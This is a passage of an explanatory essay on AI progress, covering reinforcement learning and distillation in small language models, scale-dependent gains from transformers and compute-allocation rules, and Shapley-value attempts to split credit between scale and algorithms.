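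The 18% is a favourable result, because the researchers report the runs that worked. Some random seeds failed when reinforcement learning started from copies of the model saved before 10 billion tokens. In one failed run, the training reward rose almost exactly as it did in a successful run, but the reward on problems kept out of training stayed at 10%, which the model earned just for the format of its answers. With copies saved from 10 billion tokens onwards, the failures stopped, and reinforcement learning alone did about as well on GSM8K as the usual fine-tuning on worked solutions followed by reinforcement learning.

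The reinforcement learning also involved a large amount of training. Ten passes over about 80,000 problems, with 32 attempts at each, come to roughly 26 million attempts. If an attempt averaged 150 tokens, the model generated about 4 billion tokens, as many as the earliest copy was pretrained on. Describing the result as "reasoning from 4 billion tokens" therefore leaves out much of the training.

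Reinforcement learning helped less on the harder problems of MATH. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies, both of which required pretraining a new model from scratch. One model had four times as many parameters and was trained on the same text. The other was the original size but was trained on an extra 10 billion tokens, mostly mathematics. The compute figures come from the usual rule of thumb.

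| Model | Pretraining tokens | Pretraining compute (FLOPs) | Gain from reinforcement learning on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 50 billion | 3.0 × 10²⁰ | The starting point for comparison |
| 4 billion parameters | 50 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ | Not substantially larger |
| 1 billion parameters, more mathematics | 60 billion | 3.6 × 10²⁰ | Much larger |

The extra text took 20% more compute and the extra parameters 300% more. But of the two models trained on 50 billion tokens, the larger did better both before and after reinforcement learning. Its size had already raised its score before reinforcement learning began, so the gain from reinforcement learning leaves out most of the benefit of size.

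The extra text was also unusually similar to the test. More than a billion tokens of it were solutions to MATH-style problems, and in total it roughly doubled the mathematics in the model's training data. The researchers didn't train a model with 10 billion extra tokens of ordinary text, so they can't say how much of the improvement came from the mathematics and how much from training on more text.

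This result seems to contradict the finding by Tan's group that reinforcement learning works faster in larger Qwen2.5 models. But those models were trained on about 18 trillion tokens, 360 times as many as Bansal's. A larger model may need to be trained on enough relevant text before its size makes further training more productive.

A base model's success rate on the test problems predicted its score after reinforcement learning well. On MATH, this held across all three kinds of pretraining. This fits the idea that size helps because larger models can already do more before reinforcement learning, although we would expect better models to usually stay better anyway.

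The training also raised pass@32 on GSM8K as well as pass@1, so it did more than bring out answers the base model already found easily. When fine-tuning on worked solutions came first, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32, the pattern Yue and colleagues had reported. The earlier fine-tuning may explain some of the narrowing researchers have blamed on reinforcement learning, but 32 attempts are too few to show everything a base model can solve.

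### Making Llama respond like Qwen

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, used reinforcement learning to train models on as few as eight problems, with an answer key that was up to 90% wrong, or with rewards that need no key, such as a majority vote. After training on eight mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters had gained 32 points on MATH-500 by the time its training reward levelled off. An instruction-tuned Llama model with twice as many parameters had gained 11.

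Llama learned its eight training problems faster than Qwen did. But when another language model read the solutions, it judged that Llama's reasoning often didn't support its answers, even the correct ones. Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama was memorising answers while Qwen was learning a method. They also tested whether Llama had explored too little, and found that its attempts at a problem varied more than Qwen's.

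They then varied Llama's training before reinforcement learning. They trained one copy of the 3-billion-parameter base model on 52 billion more tokens of mathematics and left another unchanged. They fine-tuned each version in two ways on 43,500 problems, with either the full reasoning or only the final solution. The table shows how the four models responded to reinforcement learning with eight problems, with an answer key that was 70% wrong, and with majority votes.

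| Earlier training | Fine-tuned on final solutions | Fine-tuned on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Original base model | No real improvement | Modest gains with eight problems and majority votes, none with the faulty key |
| With 52 billion more tokens of mathematics | Modest gains with the faulty key only | The largest gains under all three conditions |

In the paper's results, the mathematical pretraining made Llama respond like Qwen only when combined with the reasoning examples, though the paper at one point attributes this to the pretraining without that qualification. Llama had already been trained on about 9 trillion tokens, so the new mathematics added just 0.6%. Gandhi's 8.3 million tokens were less than a millionth of the original amount, but they prepared the model for only one game.

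Size did matter in one case in the same experiments. On puzzles about graphs, which are rare in training text, the smaller models failed all 16 attempts at every problem, so reinforcement learning had no correct answers to reward. The researchers had to use models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Even the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had trained heavily on mathematics, levelled off early on the puzzles and needed more problems to learn well, much as Llama had on mathematics. A smaller model apparently needs training text that fits the task closely, whereas a larger one can get some use out of loosely related text.

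Reinforcement learning can improve a well-prepared model with a very small change. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion parameters reached 91% on GSM8K when reinforcement learning adjusted only 13 numbers, or 26 bytes. That score alone isn't strong evidence, because Kurtulush got 91.1% from a Qwen2.5 model of similar size by prompting it for a chain of thought. The results are more informative on harder tests, including AIME, where the method kept 90% of the improvement while training a thousandth as many parameters.

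Twenty-six bytes can't hold much mathematics, so the model must have learned nearly all the mathematics it used during pretraining. Fine-tuning on written solutions needed changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues used a model already pretrained on an enormous amount of text, so their result doesn't mean that any model can learn to reason from so small a change.

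### Distillation and borrowed scale

One objection is that these small models still depend on scale. Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, so a large model's training contributes to the result even though nobody needs the large model afterwards.

In the simplest version of distillation, a teacher model writes out solutions and a student model learns to predict them token by token. Every token shows the student what to write next, so it gets much more guidance than it would from reinforcement learning, which gives one reward for a whole attempt. The student can also learn from solutions it would never have found.

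In DeepSeek's comparison at 32 billion parameters, training on R1's solutions beat reinforcement learning alone by about 26 points on AIME 2024. The distilled model scored 72.6%, close to the 79.8% that *DeepSeek-R1* reports for R1, which has about 21 times as many parameters. The distilled model also outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini on programming and mathematics tasks, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*.

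The method also works on much smaller students. In a comparison by Zhao, Chang and colleagues, the ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 with 1.54 billion parameters scored 2.5% on AIME 2024, while a Qwen model of the same size distilled from R1 scored 29.1%.

A student can also learn from more than the teacher's finished text. In the second stage of MobileLLM's training, the teacher supplied its probabilities for every possible next token, so the student could learn which alternatives were nearly as good. For MNN-Pocket, the Alibaba team used reinforcement learning to train four teachers, one each for knowledge, instructions, mathematics and code. The student wrote its own attempts at tasks, and the teacher for each subject guided it on those attempts. This lets the student learn from situations that its own mistakes lead to, which may never appear in a teacher's solutions.

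Small models are also trained on far more text for their size than the large models of 2020 were. The compute figures below exclude teacher models and later training.

| Model | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3 × 10²³ |
| Qwen3 (2025) | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 60,000 | 1.3 × 10²³ |
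| MobileLLM-R1 (2025) | 0.95 billion | 4.2 trillion | 4,400 | 2.4 × 10²² |
| MNN-Pocket (2026) | 0.3 billion | 4.1 trillion | 14,000 | 7 × 10²¹ |

MobileLLM-R1 has 72 times fewer parameters than the 68-billion-parameter LaMDA model, but its training used only about 5 times less compute. That reduction disappears if we include the compute used to train its teacher. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 9 trillion tokens, the figure Rahman's group gives for the Llama models they used, would have taken about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOPs, or 18 times as much as training the student.

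Other models probably contributed as well. MobileLLM's final stage used 6.2 million long solutions, too many to write by hand, so larger models must have produced most of them. MNN-Pocket's developers say they used leading models to add intermediate steps and explanations to some of its mathematics and code.

The objection is largely right for these finished products. They show that a small model can reason, but not that anyone could have built it without larger ones. The same teacher can train thousands of students, so it would be unfair to count all the compute used to train it against one of them, but the first student still required all of that compute.

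The controlled experiments' gains are harder to attribute to help from a larger model. Claude wrote the examples that prepared Llama for Countdown, but examples with wrong answers worked equally well, so the benefit didn't come from Claude's greater skill at the game. In the web-page experiment, the same 32-billion-parameter model rewrote both groups of text, but only one group helped. Bansal's reinforcement learning used final answers without any teacher's reasoning, and the model had been trained on only 4 billion tokens before its first success.

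DeepSeek's comparison also leaves open how much a model needs a teacher, since Xiaomi's much smaller model later got a better result from reinforcement learning alone. But Xiaomi's pretraining data may include text that larger models generated.

Moving compute into training has practical value even when the total doesn't fall. On a Samsung Galaxy S22 phone, the 950-million-parameter MobileLLM model generates about 31 tokens a second at short lengths. The 8-billion-parameter Llama generates fewer than 3 and runs out of memory at 2,000 tokens, too few for most long chains of thought.

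### What small models still lose

Small models learn procedures more easily than facts. Before its final training, the 360-million-parameter MobileLLM solved 39.4% of GSM8K's math problems but scored only 26.8% on MMLU's exam questions, barely better than guessing. The 950-million-parameter version scored 47.4% on MMLU, and DeepSeek-R1 scores 90.8%. Training on more text can make up for part of the difference. The smallest Qwen3 base model has fewer parameters than the larger MobileLLM but scores 52.4% after training on more than eight times as much text.

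Concentrating on mathematics and code also involves a trade-off, because a small model's high scores on those tests can come partly from giving up points on others. On a set of common-sense tests, the 140-million-parameter MobileLLM averages 44.3%, while SmolLM2 with 135 million averages 50.7%, even though MobileLLM is far ahead on GSM8K. At around 360 million parameters, SmolLM2 leads on common sense by a similar margin.

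Fine-tuning a small model on a single subject can leave it very weak in others. When the researchers trained the 950-million-parameter model only on mathematical reasoning examples, it scored 57.4% on MATH and 0.0% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. With only programming examples, it scored 12.0% on LiveCodeBench and 16.2% on MATH. Training on mathematics, science and code together gave 57.8% on MATH and 13.7% on LiveCodeBench, so the model could learn both skills. Its MMLU score varied with the training mixture, from 39.9% with programming alone to 45.6% with science alone.

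In Bansal's 1-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning on worked solutions lowered scores on six tests outside mathematics by an average of 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. Distillation from written solutions is the same kind of fine-tuning, so the quickest way to teach a small model to reason may also weaken its other abilities more than reinforcement learning does.

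## Changes to pretraining that pay off more at larger scale

Prompting, reinforcement learning and self-critique all start from a pretrained model. Changes to pretraining itself can also help more at larger scale. A new network design may reduce the compute needed by a modest amount in a small trial and a hundredfold in a large one, while other improvements save the same proportion at any scale.

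### Two designs with different slopes

Before transformers took over in the late 2010s, most language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size. At each token, learned "gates" control how much of the old summary to keep and how much new information to add. If the summary loses a detail, the model can't recover it. A transformer keeps a record of every token in the passage, and its attention heads can use any of those records directly.

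To compare two designs, researchers train each at several sizes and plot the loss against training compute. Part of the loss never goes away, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest usually falls as a power law:

loss − E = A × C^(−α).

E is the part that remains, C is the training compute, and A and α are constants for each design. When both axes are logarithmic, this gives a straight line whose steepness is α.

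If two designs have the same α, their lines are parallel, so a design that needs half the compute of the other in a small run also needs half in a huge one. This saving is scale-independent. If the better design has a larger α, the lines spread apart and the saving is scale-dependent, because the factor it saves grows with the amount of compute used.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured an exponent α of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers. At these values, halving the reducible part of the loss takes about 1,700 times the compute with a transformer and about 31,000 times with an LSTM. Each halving therefore multiplies the transformer's compute advantage by about 18.

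### Many small savings and two growing ones

Gundlach and colleagues first swapped components of a 3.6-million-parameter transformer one at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

| Change | Factor of compute saved |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| A newer optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters (AdamW for SGD) | 1.67 |
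| A newer way of marking each token's position | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function, which transforms the signals inside a layer | 1.17 |
| A different schedule for the size of the training steps | less than 1.05 |

These savings don't multiply. When the researchers put four older components back at once, the model needed 1.33 times the compute, not the 3.55 times they would expect from multiplying the separate results. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in the Model T because the other parts don't fit it. Testing one component at a time can therefore exaggerate the value of each.

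The savings also hardly changed with scale. The transformer with the four older components had an α of 0.089, so its line was nearly parallel to the modern transformer's. The choice of optimiser also made little difference to the slope.

By contrast, the modern transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM grew as the target loss fell. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a loss of 5.3, a figure that includes the effect of the transformer's newer components, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4.

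The other change is a rule for dividing compute between parameters and text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. DeepMind's work on Chinchilla in 2022 showed that parameters and text should grow roughly together. With 10²² FLOPs, the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues used give about 41 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens under the older rule, but 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens under the newer one. Switching to the newer rule cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOPs, 3.4 at 10²² and 7 at 10²³. The reduction grows because the older rule's split gets further from the best one at larger budgets, even though the architecture stays the same.

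Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, their figure for a notable model in 2023. (The largest runs were far bigger. PaLM had used nearly 200 times as much in 2022.)

| Change | Factor saved at 2023 compute | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with the older rule for dividing compute | 352 | 72% |
| Older rule to Chinchilla's rule | 3.7 | 16% |
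| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |

The factors multiply to about 3,360. Calculating each factor's share requires taking logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that sum.

In 2024, a group led by Anson Ho estimated that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The reconstruction gives a figure 6.5 times smaller, but it explains how so few ideas could produce such a large gain. For a developer with only 10¹⁶ FLOPs, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a saving of perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give over ten years.

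### How much rests on extrapolation

The transformers in the scaling experiments had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million. By the usual rule of thumb, that LSTM took about 10¹⁷ FLOPs to train, so the 2023 figures extrapolate the LSTM line to more than 100,000 times that compute. Even the 29-fold gap seems to need some extrapolation, because an LSTM on the fitted line reaches a loss of 4.4 only at about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs.

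Over such a distance, small errors in slope change the total greatly. When the researchers made the difference between the two slopes 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs fixed, the total saving ranged from 485 to 35,860. The ICML abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gave a total of 6,930, about twice the current one. The share due to scale-dependent changes has been steadier. It was close to 90% in that abstract, and the two changes still accounted for most of the saving in the sensitivity tests. The evidence that a few scale-dependent changes dominate is therefore much better than the evidence for any particular total.

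The slope also describes only one kind of LSTM, a plain single-layer network of the sort used before transformers. Two-layer versions did worse at every size tested, but researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time doing the same for LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap.

A redesigned LSTM does far better. *xLSTM* (2024) changed the gates and the memory structure, and concluded that LSTMs scaled to billions of parameters can perform at least as well as transformers. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) reported 672 training runs on models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters. At equal compute, xLSTM reached a lower loss than a Llama-style transformer across the whole range. Part of the reason is that the compute needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length, and these runs used passages of 8,192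 tokens, against 128 in Gundlach's experiments. Several of the researchers work for a company that develops xLSTM, and they compared it with only one kind of transformer. Still, the loss of a network that reads text one token at a time evidently doesn't have to fall slowly as compute grows.

Some of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues treated as scale-independent may not be. The largest is mixture-of-experts, a design that lets a model have more parameters by using only some of them for each token. They assumed a constant twofold compute saving, taken from the literature. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites two other studies in which the saving grows with scale. One estimates a sevenfold saving at 10²² FLOPs, and the other a 20-fold saving at 10²⁰. If either study is right, the 88% figure is too low.

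The experiments also left out improvements in training text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using combinations of public datasets and model recipes from 2019 to 2025, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiplied, the total would be a factor of 44, but their measured yearly rate for both together comes to only about 15 over six years.

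Their ranking of data above design may not hold for large models. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters most for models with little spare capacity, and that newer designs were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible, by keeping training stable and within memory limits. Forethought cites a paper on data filtering which found that filtering helps less as compute grows, until using all the text works best. Filtering would then help small runs and hurt large ones, which is the opposite of the transformer's pattern.

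### An earlier case in computer vision

Researchers had seen a similar reversal in image recognition. The standard design was the convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image. This builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that an object looks much the same wherever it appears. In 2020, Google researchers introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. It has to learn most of these regularities from its training images.

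The vision transformer did worse than comparable convolutional networks when both were pretrained on about 1.3 million images. With about 14 million images they performed roughly equally well, and with about 300 million the vision transformer did better. A laboratory with only the smallest dataset would have had good reason to reject the vision transformer.

The relevant scale here was the amount of training data. The built-in assumptions helped when examples were scarce but became a limitation once there were enough to learn from, as expected from Sutton's bitter lesson.

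The published fits for the LSTM and the transformer also cross if we extend them down to around 10¹³ FLOPs, below which the LSTM would be the better choice. The exact point means little because the fits used only runs above 10¹⁶ FLOPs, but the crossing shows that a network design can have a size threshold too.

### Progress measured from different reference points

When savings depend on scale, the measured speed of progress depends on what researchers compare against. Suppose a developer trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer design every year, with a budget that grows at the historical rate of about 4.1-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the algorithm appears to become 63% more efficient every year compared with an LSTM, because its saving over the LSTM grows with the budget. It shows no improvement compared with an ordinary transformer, because they assume that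 saving is twofold at every scale.

Both measurements are correct, and the developer invented nothing new between them. A steady trend in algorithmic efficiency can therefore come from steady spending on compute. The trend also doesn't guarantee future progress, since a design's advantage over LSTMs can keep growing indefinitely without the design improving on the models people use now.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) warns that most published estimates of algorithmic progress ignore this effect or lack the data to detect it. Its author, Anson Ho, includes his own earlier work in the criticism. He thinks scale-dependence is plausible but not settled, because the evidence comes largely from one paper and an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude.

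### Consequences for testing and forecasts

Gundlach and colleagues warn that small trials can miss ideas that would help at larger scale, including some that make small models worse. Small trials can also lead researchers to the wrong choice. Kaplan's rule for dividing compute came partly from experiments on models that were too small, and following it did little harm at 10²⁰ FLOPs. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the many changes that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

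Testing at several small sizes is much safer than testing at one, because it shows how a technique's benefit changes with scale. In the LSTM comparison, the transformer's growing advantage was visible even in tiny models. This approach works for loss, but it works less well for a technique whose benefit doesn't show until the model can do part of the task. Epoch AI suggests that training a model like GPT-2 for reasoning would probably have been a waste of time, however many versions a laboratory tried.

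Developers with more compute also gain more from the same published ideas. The transformer may be worth a factor of hundreds or thousands at the largest compute budgets, but perhaps only ten or twenty for a small laboratory. A developer can still benefit without the largest budget. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, compared with 30.8 million on faster chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model. The changes that helped DeepSeek most work best at scale.

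How much this advantage matters depends on how people measure performance. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that if a score has a ceiling, a developer with a fixed budget eventually catches up with one whose budget keeps growing, as long as both benefit from better hardware and algorithms. If a measure has no ceiling, such as the length of the programming task a model can finish, the gap may last or widen. For example, two models that fail on 1% and 0.1% of tasks have similar scores of 99% and 99.9%, but the second completes about ten times as many tasks per failure. The proof assumes that both developers gain equally from new algorithms, so algorithms that help more at larger scale could slow the catching up.

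If most efficiency gains from new algorithms appear only as compute budgets grow, then a halt in compute growth would also slow algorithmic progress, whether the cause was power shortages, chip supply or regulation. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) supports a similar view with different evidence. It attributes a growth factor of nearly 5,000 at the frontier to compute and only 7.5 to algorithmic improvements shared by all developers. Forethought concludes that limiting the size of training runs would hold back AI for longer than earlier estimates implied. Suppressing new algorithms while compute keeps growing would be harder, because larger runs make the good ones easier to notice. At today's compute budgets, for example, even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM.

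Some evidence suggests that progress has not stopped completely. Epoch AI observes that capabilities improved over the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. The smallest Qwen3 model also scores slightly higher than PaLM on GSM8K, despite using far less compute.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept that past progress favoured large scales but question what follows from it. They illustrate the pessimistic case with a formula in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With A and T both at 10, capability is 100. Doubling A alone leaves it at 100, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. Doubling both raises it to 400. Under this formula, if AI systems took over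 the research but compute stayed fixed, progress would soon stop.

They object that researchers may have found ideas suited to large runs *because* compute was growing. A laboratory that expects ten times the compute next year has good reason to look for designs that will use it well, and little reason to perfect small runs. It also couldn't have tested designs that only work with more compute than anyone had. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs, as Cunningham and colleagues say academic groups already do to some extent.

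Nobody has run that experiment at the frontier. In the nearest measurement, Patel and Han found that public methods made small training runs about 1.57 times as efficient each year, well below the threefold yearly gain in the usual estimates for pretraining. But most of those methods came from people preparing for larger runs, so the 1.57 figure may understate what a field with a fixed budget could achieve.

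## Dividing credit between two causes that interact

When ideas and compute strengthen each other, part of the improvement needs both, and no further measurement will show how to split that part between them. People who argue over whether progress came from ideas or from compute assume that they can make this split. Four of PaLM's GSM8K scores, in percent, show the problem.

| PaLM model | Ordinary prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
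|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

The larger model alone adds 13.0 points, the new prompt alone takes away 0.8, and the two together add 52.0. What remains of the 52.0 after subtracting the separate effects is the interaction:

56.9 − 17.9 − 4.1 + 4.9 = 39.8.

The 0.8-point drop is within sampling error, but the interaction is far too large to be due to chance. If the four scores are treated as separate samples, the interaction's margin of error is about plus or minus 4 points.

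"Scale" here covers both parameters and training compute, which the four scores can't separate.

### Rules for sharing the 52 points

One way to assign credit is to make the changes one at a time and record what each adds, but the result depends on which change comes first.

| Order | Credit to scale | Credit to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model first, then the prompt | 13.0 | 39.0 |
| Prompt first, then the larger model | 52.8 | −0.8 |
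| Average of the two orders | 32.9 | 19.1 |

Adding the changes one at a time credits the whole interaction to whichever comes last. The prompt's share of the improvement is three quarters if it is added after the model is scaled up, and negative if it is added before.

The average in the bottom row is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 to divide what a group of players earns together. It gives scale 63% of the 52.0 points. But the same calculation gives the larger share to the chain of thought if it starts from the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model, which scored 9.6% with the ordinary prompt and 29.9% with the chain of thought.

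| Order, starting from 62 billion parameters | Credit to scale | Credit to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model first, then the prompt | 8.3 | 39.0 |
| Prompt first, then the larger model | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| Average of the two orders | 17.65 | 29.65 |

The prompt now gets 63% of the credit. Only the starting model has changed, while the final system, the prompt and the rule are the same as before. The prompt already works at 62 billion parameters, so the comparison no longer includes the growth that made it work.

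Even with the start and end fixed, the Shapley value still depends on where along the way the credit is divided. Suppose a developer goes from the small model with the ordinary prompt, which scores 4.9%, to the largest model with the chain of thought, which scores 56.9%. Dividing the credit once, over the whole change, gives scale 32.9 points. If the developer first moves to 62 billion parameters, divides the credit for that step, and then enlarges the model again and adopts the prompt together, scale gets 4.7 + 17.65, or about 22 points in total. If the developer instead moves to 62 billion parameters and adopts the prompt in the first stage, then enlarges the model again in the second, scale gets about 42.

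Another rule divides the joint effect in proportion to what each cause does alone. Gundlach and colleagues use a version of this rule, on a logarithmic scale, to divide the savings from several small changes to the transformer. The rule fails on PaLM's scores. Scale alone adds 13.0 points and the prompt alone adds −0.8, so a proportional division gives scale 55.4 points and the prompt −3.4, even though removing the prompt would lower the large model's score by 39 points.

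### The axiom that splits the interaction

The Shapley value has a better justification than "take the average". *Shapley-like values without symmetry* (2018) sets out the classic theorem, that it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole gain.
- Null player: a cause that never changes the result gets nothing.
- Additivity: if a gain is the sum of two separate gains, each cause's share is the sum of its shares in the two.
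- Symmetry: two causes that always make the same difference get the same share.

Additivity makes it possible to break PaLM's gain into pieces and apply the other conditions to each:

1. The larger model brings 13.0 points by itself. The prompt plays no part in this piece, so scale gets all of it.
2. The prompt brings −0.8 points by itself, and it gets all of that.
3. Another 39.8 points appear only when both are present. Within this piece neither cause does anything without the other, so symmetry requires equal shares of 19.9.

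The totals are 13.0 + 19.9 = 32.9 for scale and −0.8 + 19.9 = 19.1 for the prompt, the same as before. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) gives the general version. A group's Harsanyi dividend is the surplus it creates beyond what its smaller subgroups create, and the Shapley value divides this dividend equally among the group's members.

The symmetry axiom therefore decides the dispute, and adopting it means choosing in advance to split the interaction equally. An equal split seems fair for two business partners who can earn nothing apart. It is harder to defend for eight handwritten examples and an enormous training run, which are alike only in their effect on the score. Anyone who thinks credit should reflect cost, difficulty or originality has a reason to reject equal shares, and the scores are not evidence against that view.

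*Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) describes what happens without symmetry. The mathematician Robert Weber replaced it with a weaker condition, monotonicity, under which a cause that can only help never gets a negative share. The rules that remain are all the weighted averages of the possible orders. If the order that starts with the larger model gets weight w, then

credit to scale = 13.0w + 52.8(1 − w).

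Scale can get from 13.0 to 52.8 points of credit, depending on w. Setting w to about two thirds would give scale and the prompt 26 points each. If w instead followed historical order, so that each change got credit for what it added when it arrived, the same prompt would get 39.0 points if it was invented after the large model but −0.8 points if it was invented before.

### Shapley shares in estimates of AI progress

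In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) used the Shapley value to divide progress in image recognition between algorithms and scale. They fitted an equation to models' results on ImageNet, a standard test. The equation predicts accuracy from a model's training compute, training data and year of publication, with the year standing in for the quality of the algorithms. The credit each factor gets depends on the order in which an old model's values are replaced, one at a time, with a new model's, so they averaged over all six orders.

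*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) did the same for language models, using the prediction error of about 230 models on ordinary text. The table shows the share of the improvement each study assigns to algorithms, for two end points and several starting points.

| From | To | Share due to algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | BiT-L (images) | 40.8% |
| ResNet50 | BiT-L | 30.7% |
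| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 24.9% |
| Recurrent network of 2012 | GPT-3 (text) | 18.9% |
| LSTM of 2016 | GPT-3 | 10.7% |
| Transformer of 2018 | GPT-3 | 7.2% |

Across all their pairs of models, Erdil and Besiroglu's figures range from 25% to 71%, and Ho and colleagues' range from 5% to 40%. The spread comes from choosing different pairs of models, not from measurement error, which is a separate problem. Some of the variation reflects real history, since developers increased compute faster in the later years. But the share of progress that came from algorithms is defined only for a specific pair of models. Measured rates of progress in pretraining also depend on the reference point.

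The equations in both studies also leave out the kind of interaction seen in PaLM's scores. In each, a year of better algorithms is equivalent to a fixed multiple of compute or data, whatever the size of the model. Such an equation can't represent a technique that hurts small models and helps large ones. Ho and colleagues warn that recent inventions may bring little or no benefit in much smaller models. They also tried equations in which the benefit of scale changes over time, and these fitted their data nearly as well as the one they chose. The data therefore could not rule out a stronger interaction than the published shares allow for.

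### Bricks, mortar and crossing lines

Long before AI researchers had this argument, geneticists argued over how much of a trait comes from genes and how much from the environment. Richard Lewontin's *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974) uses the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if the first man only prepares mortar for the second to use, weighing the amount of mortar against the amount of brick would be an absurd way to divide the credit for the wall. Lewontin thought it just as absurd to ask how much of a plant's height comes from fertiliser and how much from water.

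Statisticians usually avoid the absurd question by asking about differences instead. An analysis of variance starts with a population, such as a field of plants, and divides each plant's deviation from the average height:

deviation = effect of genotype + effect of environment + interaction + chance.

The effect of a genotype here is the average height of all plants with that genotype, minus the average height of the whole field. Lewontin objected that these averages depend on which genotypes and environments the field contains. The analysis is "local", meaning it describes one population at one time and can't show how the causes work in general.

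PaLM's four scores can illustrate this. Imagine a collection of models in which half use each prompt, and vary the share that have 540 billion parameters, with the rest having 8 billion. This is how the variance in their GSM8K scores divides:

| Share of large models | Due to scale | Due to the prompt | Interaction | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | 2% | 26% | 136 |
| 50% | 59% | 20% | 21% | 461 |
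| 90% | 22% | 70% | 8% | 440 |

An analyst would conclude that the prompt hardly matters if most models were small, and that it matters more than anything else if most were large. The models and the prompt are the same in every row, and only the proportion of small to large models changes.

In the middle row, where all four combinations are equally common, the large models score 32.9 points more than the small ones on average, and models using chain of thought score 19.1 points more than those without it. These differences are the Shapley shares. So the Shapley value treats the four combinations as if they were equally common, and Lewontin's objection applies to it too.

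Lewontin showed that removing a source of variation can increase the total variance. The variance due to a cause is therefore not always the amount that would disappear if the cause stopped varying, though people often read it that way. In the first row of the table, giving every model 540 billion parameters would raise the variance from 136 to 380, because every model would then be large enough for the choice of prompt to matter.

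The most damaging mistake Lewontin described was to infer from such an analysis what an intervention could achieve. Even if genes account for all the variation in a trait within a population, a simple change in the environment may still alter the trait completely. Similarly, if nobody had yet tried chain-of-thought prompting, differences in scale would have accounted for all the variation among these models. Nobody could have inferred from that analysis that eight examples could triple the largest model's score.

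Lewontin thought researchers should study the norm of reaction, a table or graph of the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. He cited classic work on plants from different habitats showing that the effects of genotype and environment were far from additive. He also plotted the survival of fruit-fly larvae with different versions of one chromosome at 16.5, 21 and 25.5 °C. Many of the lines crossed, so which version did better depended on the temperature, and a single ranking would have been meaningless. PaLM's two prompts give the same kind of graph, with model size in place of temperature, and the lines cross at the size threshold.

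*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* uses Shapley values to divide the variation in 793 models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, among scale, progress shared by all developers, differences between companies, and a remainder. These shares depend on which models are in the sample. A sample with a narrower range of sizes would tend to give scale a smaller share, even if scale affected scores in the same way.

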